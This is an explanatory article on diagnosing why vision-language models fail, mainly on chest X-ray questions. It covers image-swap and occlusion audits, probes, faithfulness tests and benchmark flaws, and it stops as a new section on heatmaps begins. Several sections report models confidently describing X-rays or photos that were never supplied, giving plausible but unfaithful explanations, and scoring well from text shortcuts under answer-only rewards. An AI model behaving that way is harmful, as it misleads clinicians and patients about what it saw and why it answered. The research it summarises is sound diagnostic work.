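# Finding out why vision-language models fail in medicine, driving and robotics

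## What a vision-language model does, and what it means to find the cause of its error

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, or a score for how well the two match. Radiology researchers ask these models questions about X-rays, car companies use them to plan driving, and robotics laboratories have extended them to move robot arms. All of these models make errors, and the right fix depends on the reason. A model that never used the picture needs a different fix from one that received the wrong picture. Engineers call the search for that reason root-cause analysis. Electropedia's *root cause analysis* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a "systematic process to identify the cause of a fault, failure or undesired event", with the aim of removing that cause by changing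 the design, process or procedure.

Suppose a VLM receives a chest X-ray and the question "Is there a pleural effusion?" The patient has no effusion, but the model outputs "Yes". A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and on an X-ray of a standing patient it usually appears as a white area at the base of the lung. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, give a nearly identical question as a typical query for language models in radiology.

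### From pixels to "Yes"

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook for newcomers, divides modern VLMs into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder usually cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A vector that represents part of the image inside the model is called a visual token.

The encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model then averages each block of 16 neighbouring patches, leaving 256 visual tokens that each cover a square of 56 by 56 pixels. MedGemma-4b-it, the medical model that Google built on Gemma 3, works the same way, so a faint rim of fluid a few pixels thick shares a token with everything else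 in its square. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that MedGemma-4b-it's language model has 34 layers and represents each token as 2,560 numbers.

Inside the encoder, the patches exchange information before anything reaches the language model, so the token for one patch, such as the lower left corner of the film, also carries some information about the rest of the film. This helps accuracy but makes it harder to tell which part of the image an answer came from.

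A small trained layer, the projector, then converts the visual tokens into the format of text tokens, which stand for words or parts of words. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the result as one sequence, with the image first and the question after it:

$$X = [\tilde v_1, \ldots, \tilde v_{N_V},\; t_1, \ldots, t_{N_T}]$$

The image takes up most of the sequence, with 256 visual tokens to perhaps ten for the question, but its share of the tokens does not show how much it influences the answer.

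The language model processes this sequence in layers, and in each layer an operation named attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. For token $i$ the network computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every available token $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $u_j$. The attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and token $i$ receives the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}u_j$. The weights are positive and add up to one, so they are easy to draw as a heatmap over the image. Each layer runs several of these operations, or attention heads, side by side. A large weight on the base of the left lung shows that a head copied a lot from there. It does not show what the copied numbers meant, or whether a later layer made any use of them.

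After the last layer the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, appends one, and repeats. For the effusion question almost everything hangs on the first answer token. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, put yes/no questions about chest X-rays to five open VLMs. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at that position and combined them into two numbers:

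$$P(\mathrm{Yes}) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{Yes}}}{P_{\mathrm{Yes}}+P_{\mathrm{No}}}, \qquad m = \log P_{\mathrm{Yes}} - \log P_{\mathrm{No}}$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" 0.2, then $P(\mathrm{Yes})$ is 0.75 and the margin $m$ is about 1.1. A positive margin means that "Yes" is more probable than "No". A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), with a mean confidence of 97.6%. The condition was present in half of them, so its accuracy was 50.0%.

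A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. For the margin and a single pixel $x_j$ it is the derivative $\partial m/\partial x_j$, and for a small change $\delta$ to the whole image

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_j \delta_j \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j}$$

Developers train a network using gradients of its error with respect to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to an output, often use gradients with respect to the pixels or the activations, the numbers a layer produces while processing one input. Several heatmap methods start from these gradients. But a gradient approximates the effect of small changes only. If the evidence for "Yes" is already overwhelming, making a white area slightly fainter may leave $m$ almost unchanged, so the gradient is close to zero,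 yet removing the whole area could change the answer to "No".

### Models that score, write and move

The model in the effusion example generates text. In the usual design, which Hartsock and colleagues call single-stream, one language model takes in visual and text tokens together and writes its answer token by token, often with a reason.

A matching model has one encoder for images and another for text. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The model outputs only a score for how close two vectors are, not text. MedSigLIP is a matching model for medical images, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives its "zero-shot" results on chest X-ray findings, meaning results without training on labelled examples of the task. A user asks such a model the effusion question by comparing the film's score for "pleural effusion"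 with its score for the opposite phrase. A wrong "yes" means that the first score was too high relative to the second.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common way to build one. Developers take a trained VLM, reserve a small set of rarely used tokens as "action tokens" that software decodes into control commands, and train the network to imitate recorded expert movements. Driving versions output a path for the car. Unlike a wrong "Yes" about an X-ray, a wrong movement changes the next camera image, so when an arm misses a cup, the miss may be the result of many small decisions.

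### Five causes of the same "Yes"

Safety engineers distinguish several kinds of cause. *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide* (Duphily, 2014), an Aerospace Corporation handbook for the US space industry, defines a root cause as the ultimate cause whose elimination would have prevented the failure. The direct cause is the event or condition closest to the failure, which made it inevitable. A contributing cause may make the failure possible or more likely but does not produce it by itself. A probable cause is a strong candidate for root cause that has not been fully proven.

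The direct cause of the wrong "Yes" is that the margin was positive. That is nearly useless as an explanation, because it is true of practically every wrong "Yes" from any such model. Saying "the model hallucinated" doesn't help either, because it only renames the output. Duphily warns against a similar mistake in accident investigations, which should not stop at human error but go on to ask about training, procedures and oversight. The positive margin could itself have at least five different causes.

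The image may have played no part in a model's answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) describes one medical model that answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed.

A model may also base its answer on the wrong region of the image. For example, doctors drain fluid from the chest through a tube, so a network can learn to associate the tube with the fluid. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, reports the same shortcut for pneumothorax, which doctors also treat with a chest tube.

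The network may also have found the right area but given it the wrong name. A partly collapsed lower lung whitens the base of the film much as fluid does.

The model's answer may have come from a habit it learned in training. When Kale and Bajwa used their default question, which asked for a yes or no and a brief reason, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B detected 3 of 432 effusions. When they required a one-word answer, it detected 69.4% of them, and wrong "yes" answers rose by about as much. The new wording made the model more likely to say "yes" but no better at telling fluid from no fluid.

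Finally, the hospital's system may have sent another patient's X-ray. If that patient does have an effusion, the model's answer was correct for the image it received, though wrong for the intended patient, and the model needs no repair. Such a mix-up can easily go unnoticed, because even the systems that used the image in Lotfinia and colleagues' test kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label.

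These causes can also combine. Duphily describes parts that fail only when unusually high stress meets unusually weak material. Similarly, a model's mild lean towards "Yes" and a faint shadow at the lung base could together cause an error that neither would cause alone.

### Why the weights and the text do not settle it

Suppose a programmer had written an effusion detector by hand. It finds the outline of the lung, measures the angle at the lower corner and compares that angle with a threshold. After a wrong "Yes", an engineer can rerun the program on the same film, check the result of each step and find, for example, that the outline followed a rib. Engineers can inspect classical robot controllers in the same way because, as Häon and colleagues note, these rest on explicit models of kinematics (the geometry of the joints), dynamics (forces and masses) and control. A log holds the estimated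 position of the cup in centimetres, which someone can check with a ruler.

With an open VLM, the engineer can also stop after each layer and print every number, but the numbers don't come with meanings. The weights are the same for right and wrong answers, so reading them cannot show what happened on this film. The activations differ from film to film, but nobody designed any one of the 2,560 values in layer 20 to represent "fluid". The model may not even have separate stages. When Häon and colleagues examined two VLAs, they found traces of action tokens in every layer and no clear point where the model switched from working out the task to controlling the arm.

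The model generates the text that follows its answer by the same process as the answer itself. Once it has written "Yes", it is likely to go on to describe fluid at the lung base, whichever of the five causes produced the "Yes". Kale and Bajwa saw the same pattern in false negatives. Two models that missed all 432 pneumothoraces wrote fluent, anatomically specific sentences denying each one.

Asking the model what its answer depended on does not help much either. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten VLMs only one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. They asked what the answer would be with the other input added, and then added it. On the film task, the answer changed in a median of 70.1% of cases. The median rate of change that the models predicted was at most 9.6% on each of four tasks. Part of the gap came from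 the prompt, which mentioned that repeating the current answer was a normal outcome. Removing that remark raised the median predicted rate for two of the models on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, but across the alternative wordings the actual rate still exceeded the predicted rate in 52 of 64 settings.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers therefore judge an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness separately. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what determined the output. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's work of 2020. If the model wrongly answered "Yes" because of a drain in the picture, "There is fluid at the left base" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, while "There is a drain in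 the picture" would be faithful even though a radiologist would think it a bad reason. According to the radiology review, the plausible but unfaithful explanation is more worrying than the implausible but faithful one, because nobody can tell it from a faithful explanation by looking.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat the reason a model gives for its answer as a hypothesis to test, rather than judging it by eye. Their procedure extracts the visual details that the reason cites, edits them out of the image and checks whether the answer and the reason change. On 120 everyday image questions, they found substantial gaps in faithfulness. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that a test based only on outputs may show that a model is consistent with its own account without showing whether that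 account describes the computation inside the model.

### Correlation, intervention and the test for a cause

Some evidence about a model shows only that two things occur together. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Association covers questions such as whether wrong "Yes" answers are more common on films with a drain. Intervention covers what happens to the error rate when someone edits the drains out. Counterfactuals cover single cases, such as whether the model would have answered "No" on a particular film if the drain had been absent. Answering a question at one level does not answer the questions at higher levels.

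A probe is an example of association. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. On X-rays that radiologists had marked by hand, Kale and Bajwa's probes found pneumothorax in the activations of both models that never answered "yes" to it. The probes scored 0.716 and 0.746 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kale and Bajwa note that a probe does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may also be detecting something other than pneumothorax. On a second set of X-rays, where many patients had drains, leaving out the positive films with a visible drain cut the probe's score for another model from 0.786 to 0.598.

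Häon and colleagues found neurons in a VLA that were linked to words such as "fast" and "slow", and noted that the link did not prove cause. To test for cause, they held those neurons at fixed values while a simulated arm performed ten tasks. Holding the "fast" neurons made the end of the arm move 27.73% more on average than holding the "slow" ones, although the effect ranged from about zero to large depending on the settings. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, also tests for cause by intervening on the model. Papers still make causal claims more often than they run such interventions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers on how neural networks work internally and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed.

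For the effusion error, each supposed cause suggests its own change.

| Supposed cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Image not used | Swap in X-rays with and without an effusion | "Yes" for all of them |
| Wrong region | Paint out the drain | "Yes" becomes "No" |
| Right area, wrong name | Make the collapsed part of the lung look healthy | "Yes" becomes "No" |
| Habit from training | Keep the film and reword the question | The answer follows the wording |
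| Wrong file | Send the patient's own X-ray | "Yes" becomes "No" |

If the suspected cause is that the model doesn't use the image, swapping the image tests that explanation but doesn't remove the cause, which would probably take retraining. Every edit also needs a control, because a model that is nearly undecided between two answers may switch after any change to the input. Kale and Bajwa included a control in their measure of image use. They took the share of answers that flipped when they replaced the X-ray with another patient's that had the opposite label, and subtracted the share that flipped after a harmless change such as a two-degree rotation. MedGemma scored 0.418 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.075. When the edit is painting out the drain, the control is painting out a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image.

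According to Duphily's handbook, the ultimate proof of a root cause is that the fix prevents the failure from recurring, and the proposed cause must also explain every known fact. Making one error disappear is therefore not enough. The handbook's case study concerns reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. By 2007, two programmes had reported faulty wheels in orbit. Under cost and schedule pressure, investigators settled on a design flaw, but by 2009 more wheels had failed despite the fix. A second team scored wheels on several contributing factors, and its scores predicted later behaviour reasonably well, though some failures didn't match the prediction. Because the second team's explanation met the standard only in part, it is at best a probable cause, while the design flaw explanation failed.

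The claim that the drain explains the wrong "Yes" has to meet the same standard. If it is true, removing the drain from the image should change the answer, while removing a patch of the same size elsewhere should not. The model should also wrongly answer "Yes" more often on new films that show a drain but no fluid than on films that show neither. A wrong "Yes" on a film without a drain would mean that the error has at least one other cause.

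## Chest X-ray models that answer without using the X-ray

When a model wrongly answers "Yes" to a question about a pleural effusion, its answer may not be based on the X-ray. Researchers can test for this by removing or replacing the X-ray and asking the same question again. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues removed the images, while Lotfinia and colleagues mainly replaced each X-ray with another patient's. These experiments measure different things, so a model can do badly on one and passably on the other.

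### Questions without their pictures

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford assembled Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions that make sense only with a picture, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from radiology to licence plates and circuit diagrams. The team sent the questions to the models with no picture and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The team uses "mirage" to mean a description of an image that nobody supplied.

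When given no image, leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, still confidently described one more than 60% of the time on average. Asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 reported a normal film with clear lungs, no effusion and no pneumothorax. Asked the same question about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. A standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this rate to 90% to 100% for most models.

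The team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray, a heart tracing and a photograph of a mole, without attaching any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often overall, and urgent ones such as heart attack and melanoma came up frequently. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease. Still, a hospital system could easily send a similar prompt when an upload fails.

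The team then ran six standard benchmarks with and without their images. The mirage score is the fraction of its accuracy that a model keeps:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of them correctly with the images and 43.8% (456 questions) without them, so it kept about 71% of its accuracy. Across benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks and was near the top of that range on the medical ones.

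These percentages include lucky guesses. Random choice among five options gets 20% of questions right, about a third of GPT-5.1's 61.5%, and on a yes/no benchmark it gets half. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. But by their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

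Even so, GPT-5.1's 43.8% is far above chance, so the text must have helped. A question's wording can favour one option, some diseases are common, and a model may have seen the test questions during training. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the prompt included the benchmark's name.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 academic subjects and rose in five. The researchers suspect that the model works in two different modes, and that an explicit request to guess makes it more conservative, though they acknowledge that they did not look inside the model to check. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image. Whatever the reason for the drop in accuracy, this method misses some of those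 questions.

Researchers trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, without giving it the X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The language model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

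This comparison favours the small model, which was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, while the radiologists presumably had no practice on such questions. The experiment shows that a model can reach the top score on ReXVQA using only the text, but it doesn't show that any frontier model earned its score that way, because a model that can guess well without an image may still use the image when it has one.

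### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues tested more directly whether models use the image. Their 2,548 yes/no questions come from three collections built on MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of chest X-rays and reports. In 452 questions, the finding is present and a radiologist has drawn a box around it. Another 1,400 cover 13 findings, each with 50 X-rays that show it and 50 that don't, plus 100 normal X-rays. The remaining 696 ask whether a sentence from a report fits the X-ray, and 576 of those sentences contain a planted error.

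Five of the eight systems take both the image and the question. Two language models receive only the question and serve as controls. The eighth, a simple classifier on top of the RAD-DINO image encoder, receives only the image.

Suppose a film shows an effusion and a model correctly answers "Yes". The same-label swap replaces the film with one from a different patient who also has an effusion, so the answer should stay the same. The opposite-label swap brings in a patient without an effusion, so the answer should become "No". Let $C$ be the set of finding questions that a system answered correctly on the original film, and $a_j$ its original answer to question $j$. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of these answers that survive the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change under the opposite-label swap:

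$$\mathrm{UAR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C}\mathbf{1}\{a_j^{\text{same}} = a_j\}, \qquad \mathrm{OFR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C}\mathbf{1}\{a_j^{\text{opp}} \neq a_j\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A high OFR proves little by itself, since a system that answered at random would also change half its answers. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore subtract the changes that happen when the label stays the same, and name the result the swap specificity premium (SSP). With both rates in percent,

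$$\mathrm{SSP} = \mathrm{OFR} - (100 - \mathrm{UAR})$$

Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model from Google, has a UAR of 77.7 and an OFR of 53.6. It changed 22.3% of its correct answers when the patient changed but the label didn't, and 53.6% when the label changed too. The premium is the difference, $53.6 - 22.3 = 31.3$ percentage points.

The paper reports a premium of 30.9 for Gemma, which isn't exactly the difference between its UAR and OFR because the audit excludes questions Gemma left unanswered. The UAR is based on 1,189 questions and the OFR on 1,200, but the premium uses only the 1,180 that Gemma answered on the original film and after both swaps. Qwen3-VL-32B answered the same 1,150 questions in every condition, so the difference between its UAR and OFR matches the reported premium of 22.7.

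| System | Input | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | image and question | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | image and question | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | image and question | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 (finding questions only) |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | image and question | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
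| LLaVA-Med-7B | image and question | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | question only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | question only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 |

Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their rule for sorting the systems before they ran the opposite-label swap. The rule classes a system as using the image if its premium is reliably above zero, as ignoring the image if neither swap changes any correct answer, and as unstable otherwise. The first four systems in the table use the image, Mistral is unstable, and the last three ignore the image, two of them because they never receive one. The rule gave the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a Stanford collection.

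Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same (13.6%) as when it changed (15.0%), so the changes carried almost no information about the finding. The audit used a converted copy of LLaVA-Med and a compressed copy of Mistral, and did not compare either with the original. LLaVA-Med, the medical model that had always answered "Yes", mostly returned nothing when the question was shortened and no longer asked for a single word. The audit's software could extract only a few answers, all "No", from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". The swaps show that LLaVA-Med's answers did not depend on the X-ray, but the cause could be the model's weights, the conversion or the prompt.

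The four image-using systems kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the new film had the opposite label, but this doesn't show that about half of their answers came from the question. On a yes/no question, a correct answer is also correct for the new film if it stays the same under a same-label swap or flips under an opposite-label swap. The rates at which answers do this are therefore accuracies on the replacement films. For Gemma, the two rates average about 66%, where a constant answer would get 50%. A system that relied entirely on the film but often misread it would produce the same figures. The RAD-DINO classifier receives no question text, and it still kept 40.5% of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap. An answer that stays the same may therefore come from a text habit or from a misreading of the second film, and the swap can't distinguish between them.

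The text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% overall from the questions alone, above LLaVA-Med and Mistral, but always answering "No" would have scored 52.0%. It answered "Yes" to 92.6% of the finding questions, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding is always present, better than Gemma. On the 1,400 questions with a mix of present and absent findings, it scored 46.4%. The 55.3% excludes questions it declined to answer, and counting those as wrong lowers the score to 49.8%.

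Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also compared the systems on the 1,976 questions that need the X-ray. On these questions, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the control's, and MedGemma-1.5-4B's was 4.6 points higher. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on questions whose answer is "Yes" and its accuracy on questions whose answer is "No".

### Noise, a cat and a black rectangle

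The audit also replaced every X-ray with the same patch of random noise or the same photograph of a cat, or removed it. Gemma declined to answer 1,599 times when given the cat, usually because "there is no chest". When Gemma, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered a question about a finding with the noise or the cat, they always answered "No". Of the answers they got right with the real X-rays, they therefore kept only the "No" answers, between 25.1% and 41.3% of the total. If the benchmark had included more healthy patients, the same behaviour would have looked like a greater ability to answer without the image. This weakens the mirage score as a measure of image use, because accuracy without the image depends heavily on the model's default answer and how often that answer is right.

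Qwen3-VL's swap premium is well above zero, so it uses the X-ray when it has one. With the image removed, though, it gave the same answer to 64.3% of the questions it had got right, so that test alone would suggest it hardly needs the X-ray. Gemma declined every finding question when the X-ray was missing, which is safer, but its answers on real X-rays were only somewhat more sensitive to the label than Qwen3-VL's.

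Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the models relied on the relevant part of the film by blacking out the radiologist's box in the 452 films that had one. MedGemma-1.5-4B then changed 33.5% of its correct answers, Gemma 29.8%, Qwen3-VL 17.5% and the RAD-DINO classifier 6.3%. As a control, the researchers blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position in the chest. Gemma then changed about 10% of its correct answers, so roughly 20 percentage points of its 29.8% came from covering the marked region specifically.

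A low figure here is hard to interpret. The RAD-DINO classifier uses only the image, yet covering the box barely affected it, so it must have relied on evidence outside the box. Some findings had several boxes, but the test covered only one. Two radiologists checked a sample of 120 boxes and rated only 58 and 47 of them as accurate. If an answer changes more when the box is covered than under the control, that is good evidence that the region mattered, but an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

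Both models were less confident in correct answers that depended on the boxed region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% on correct answers that changed when the box was blacked out and 99.7% on those that didn't. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. The gap is probably there because answers with a small margin flip more easily. A hospital that accepted only high-confidence answers would tend to keep the ones that did not depend on the boxed region.

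### The same films in front of radiologists

Two radiologists read 200 of the films, half with the finding and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that used the image did worse than the radiologists mostly because of false alarms, answering "Yes" on 40% to 49% of the films without the finding. The radiologists saw the films at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, so resolution may account for part of the gap.

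When the marked region was blacked out, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three image-using VLMs fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. The radiologists had been asked to judge from the rest of the film if a rectangle covered what they needed, and evidently the rest often showed enough to answer. A model that still reports an effusion when the region is covered may therefore be using the rest of the film, as a radiologist would.

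Accuracy can be badly misleading. On a separate set of 80 films, all with the finding present, LLaVA-Med scored 100%, while the majority vote of three radiologists scored 76.3%.

Two experienced radiologists in the study also reviewed 22 films, including 21 on which a system had given a wrong answer, and assigned each a likely cause, such as an ambiguous case, poor image quality, a misleading feature in the image or a clear model failure. They agreed on seven of the 22, hardly more than expected by chance. They could see the film, the question and the wrong answer, so their disagreement suggests that looking at errors is a poor way to find out why a model failed.

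### Written reports and road scenes

Radiologists mostly write reports rather than answer yes/no questions. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) extended the occlusion test to models that draft whole reports. They covered particular regions of images from two chest X-ray collections with marked findings, then compared the reports from before and after, disease by disease. If the report still mentions an effusion after the researchers black out its region, they count a direct shortcut. If the effusion is still visible but drops out of the report when they cover a different disease, such as an enlarged heart, they count a contextual shortcut. This suggests that the model had been inferring the effusion from the other disease, which a yes/no test on a single box cannot reveal.

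Shortcut behaviour varied widely across eight models, and the models with the best reports did not always depend most on the right regions. The radiologists in Lotfinia and colleagues' study suggest caution about direct shortcuts, since a finding that persists may rest on legitimate evidence outside the box.

A model that writes X-ray reports can also depend on the image while making little use of its detail. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout averaged the 1,369 visual tokens of a chest X-ray into one before passing it to the language model, and report quality stayed at baseline. Averaging 14 randomly chosen tokens worked nearly as well. Each token carries some information about the rest of the X-ray, so the average can serve as a rough summary. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that the model used the image mainly as a coarse signal.

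*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) asked six open models yes/no driving questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, with the camera image and with a blank one. The models often gave confident recommendations for the blank image, though they sometimes refused. Cautious advice is often correct whatever the road looks like, so a model that tends to advise caution can score well here, much as models that tended to answer "Yes" did on the chest films where every finding was present.

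In their weather test, which resembles a swap, they added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear-weather photographs and asked the same questions again. Answers changed in 39.3% of pairs for the most sensitive model, PaliGemma 3B, and in 13.4% for the least sensitive, Moondream 2B. The expected rate is below 100% because some answers should stay the same in fog, and the measure counts wrong changes as well as right ones. Moondream's errors point more clearly to a habit of answering yes. With the real images, it was right on 76.0% of the questions whose answer was yes and 46.5% of those whose answer was no. On clear daytime scenes, where most precautions are unnecessary, it was right on 36.6%.

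### Whether blank and swapped images are a fair test

Few X-rays in a training set contain a black rectangle, so a changed answer may be a reaction to the rectangle rather than to the lost evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues concede that all their interventions move the input away from what the models trained on.

How much this matters depends on the intervention. For occlusion, researchers can use the second rectangle to measure the effect of strangeness and subtract it. Noise and the cat have no such control, so a "No" could mean either that the model found no disease or that it detected that the image was not an X-ray. The objection is weakest against swaps, because another patient's chest X-ray is an ordinary film and effusion is an ordinary thing to ask about.

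Swaps have a different weakness because they change everything in the picture at once. Suppose the original patient has an effusion and a drain, and the replacement has neither. A model that responds only to drains will change its answer from "Yes" to "No", and the audit will record that it uses the image, even though it uses the wrong part. The same could happen with the type of film, since portable X-rays taken at the bedside tend to show sicker patients. Lotfinia and colleagues recomputed the premium on the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original. For the systems that use the image, it ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all finding questions. The drop is what one would expect if the type of film gave away part of the answer, though the smaller set also has a different mix of questions. X-rays edited to remove only the finding would avoid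 the problem, and the researchers recommend them as a next step.

The objection only partly holds for missing images, because uploads do fail. Asadi and colleagues worry that a system could report a melanoma in a photograph that failed to upload.

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when the image evidence is missing or contradicts the question. Radiologists prepared 300 medical image questions and then made altered versions, for instance by greying out the relevant region or by asking about something the image contradicts. For each altered version, they decided what a safe response would be, such as refusing or correcting the question. The overall score combines accuracy on intact questions, safe responses to false premises, and reliance on the relevant region. A radiologist who had no part in building the test scored 83.3, and the best of 16 models, Claude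 Opus 4.7, scored 69.2.

### Faulty benchmarks and faulty models

The benchmarks are part of the problem. If a text-only model can get the top score on a chest X-ray test, the test does not measure how well models read X-rays. When every finding in a test is present, a model can score well by always answering "Yes". Asadi and colleagues propose a fix called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

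That figure is below the 20% expected from random choice because B-Clean deletes questions that models answered correctly by luck as well as those they had some basis for answering. Three models picking at random among five options would together delete about 49% of the questions ($1 - 0.8^3$). The remaining questions are disproportionately ones whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues present the cleaned scores only as a way to compare the models that took part in the cleaning, and the scores don't measure how well any of them interprets images.

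Cleaning the text may also miss part of the problem. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trained probes on models' activations to separate questions that provoke mirages from similar ones that don't. It hypothesises from patterns across benchmarks that there are two kinds of mirage, one driven by the wording and one by misleading cues in the image, but does not test this by intervention. If the hypothesis is right, rewriting questions would help only with the first kind.

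Better benchmarks would not stop a model from describing an X-ray it was never given, because that fault lies in the model and its training. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, starts from recent findings that models trained by reinforcement learning on text alone can match models trained the same way with images on medical image questions. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* reports that this kind of training, when it rewarded only the final answer, produced the most accurate model (58.8%) and also the one least sensitive to the image (39.8%). Such a reward does not discourage a model from relying on the text when doing so gives the right answer.

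*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) similarly argues that the ordinary training objective never covers missing or unrelated images, so models aren't taught to respond differently to them. The paper tests this by changing the training to include a stage that contrasts the correct image for each question with incorrect ones, followed by a further stage. Across ten base models, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. This is stronger evidence about the cause than any benchmark score, because the researchers changed the suspected condition and most of the error went away.

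The retrained models stopped describing blank images entirely. The remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another chest X-ray in place of the patient's own. The models also refused some valid images, which in a clinic would mean sending readable films back to a doctor.

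## Heatmaps for models that match X-rays to text

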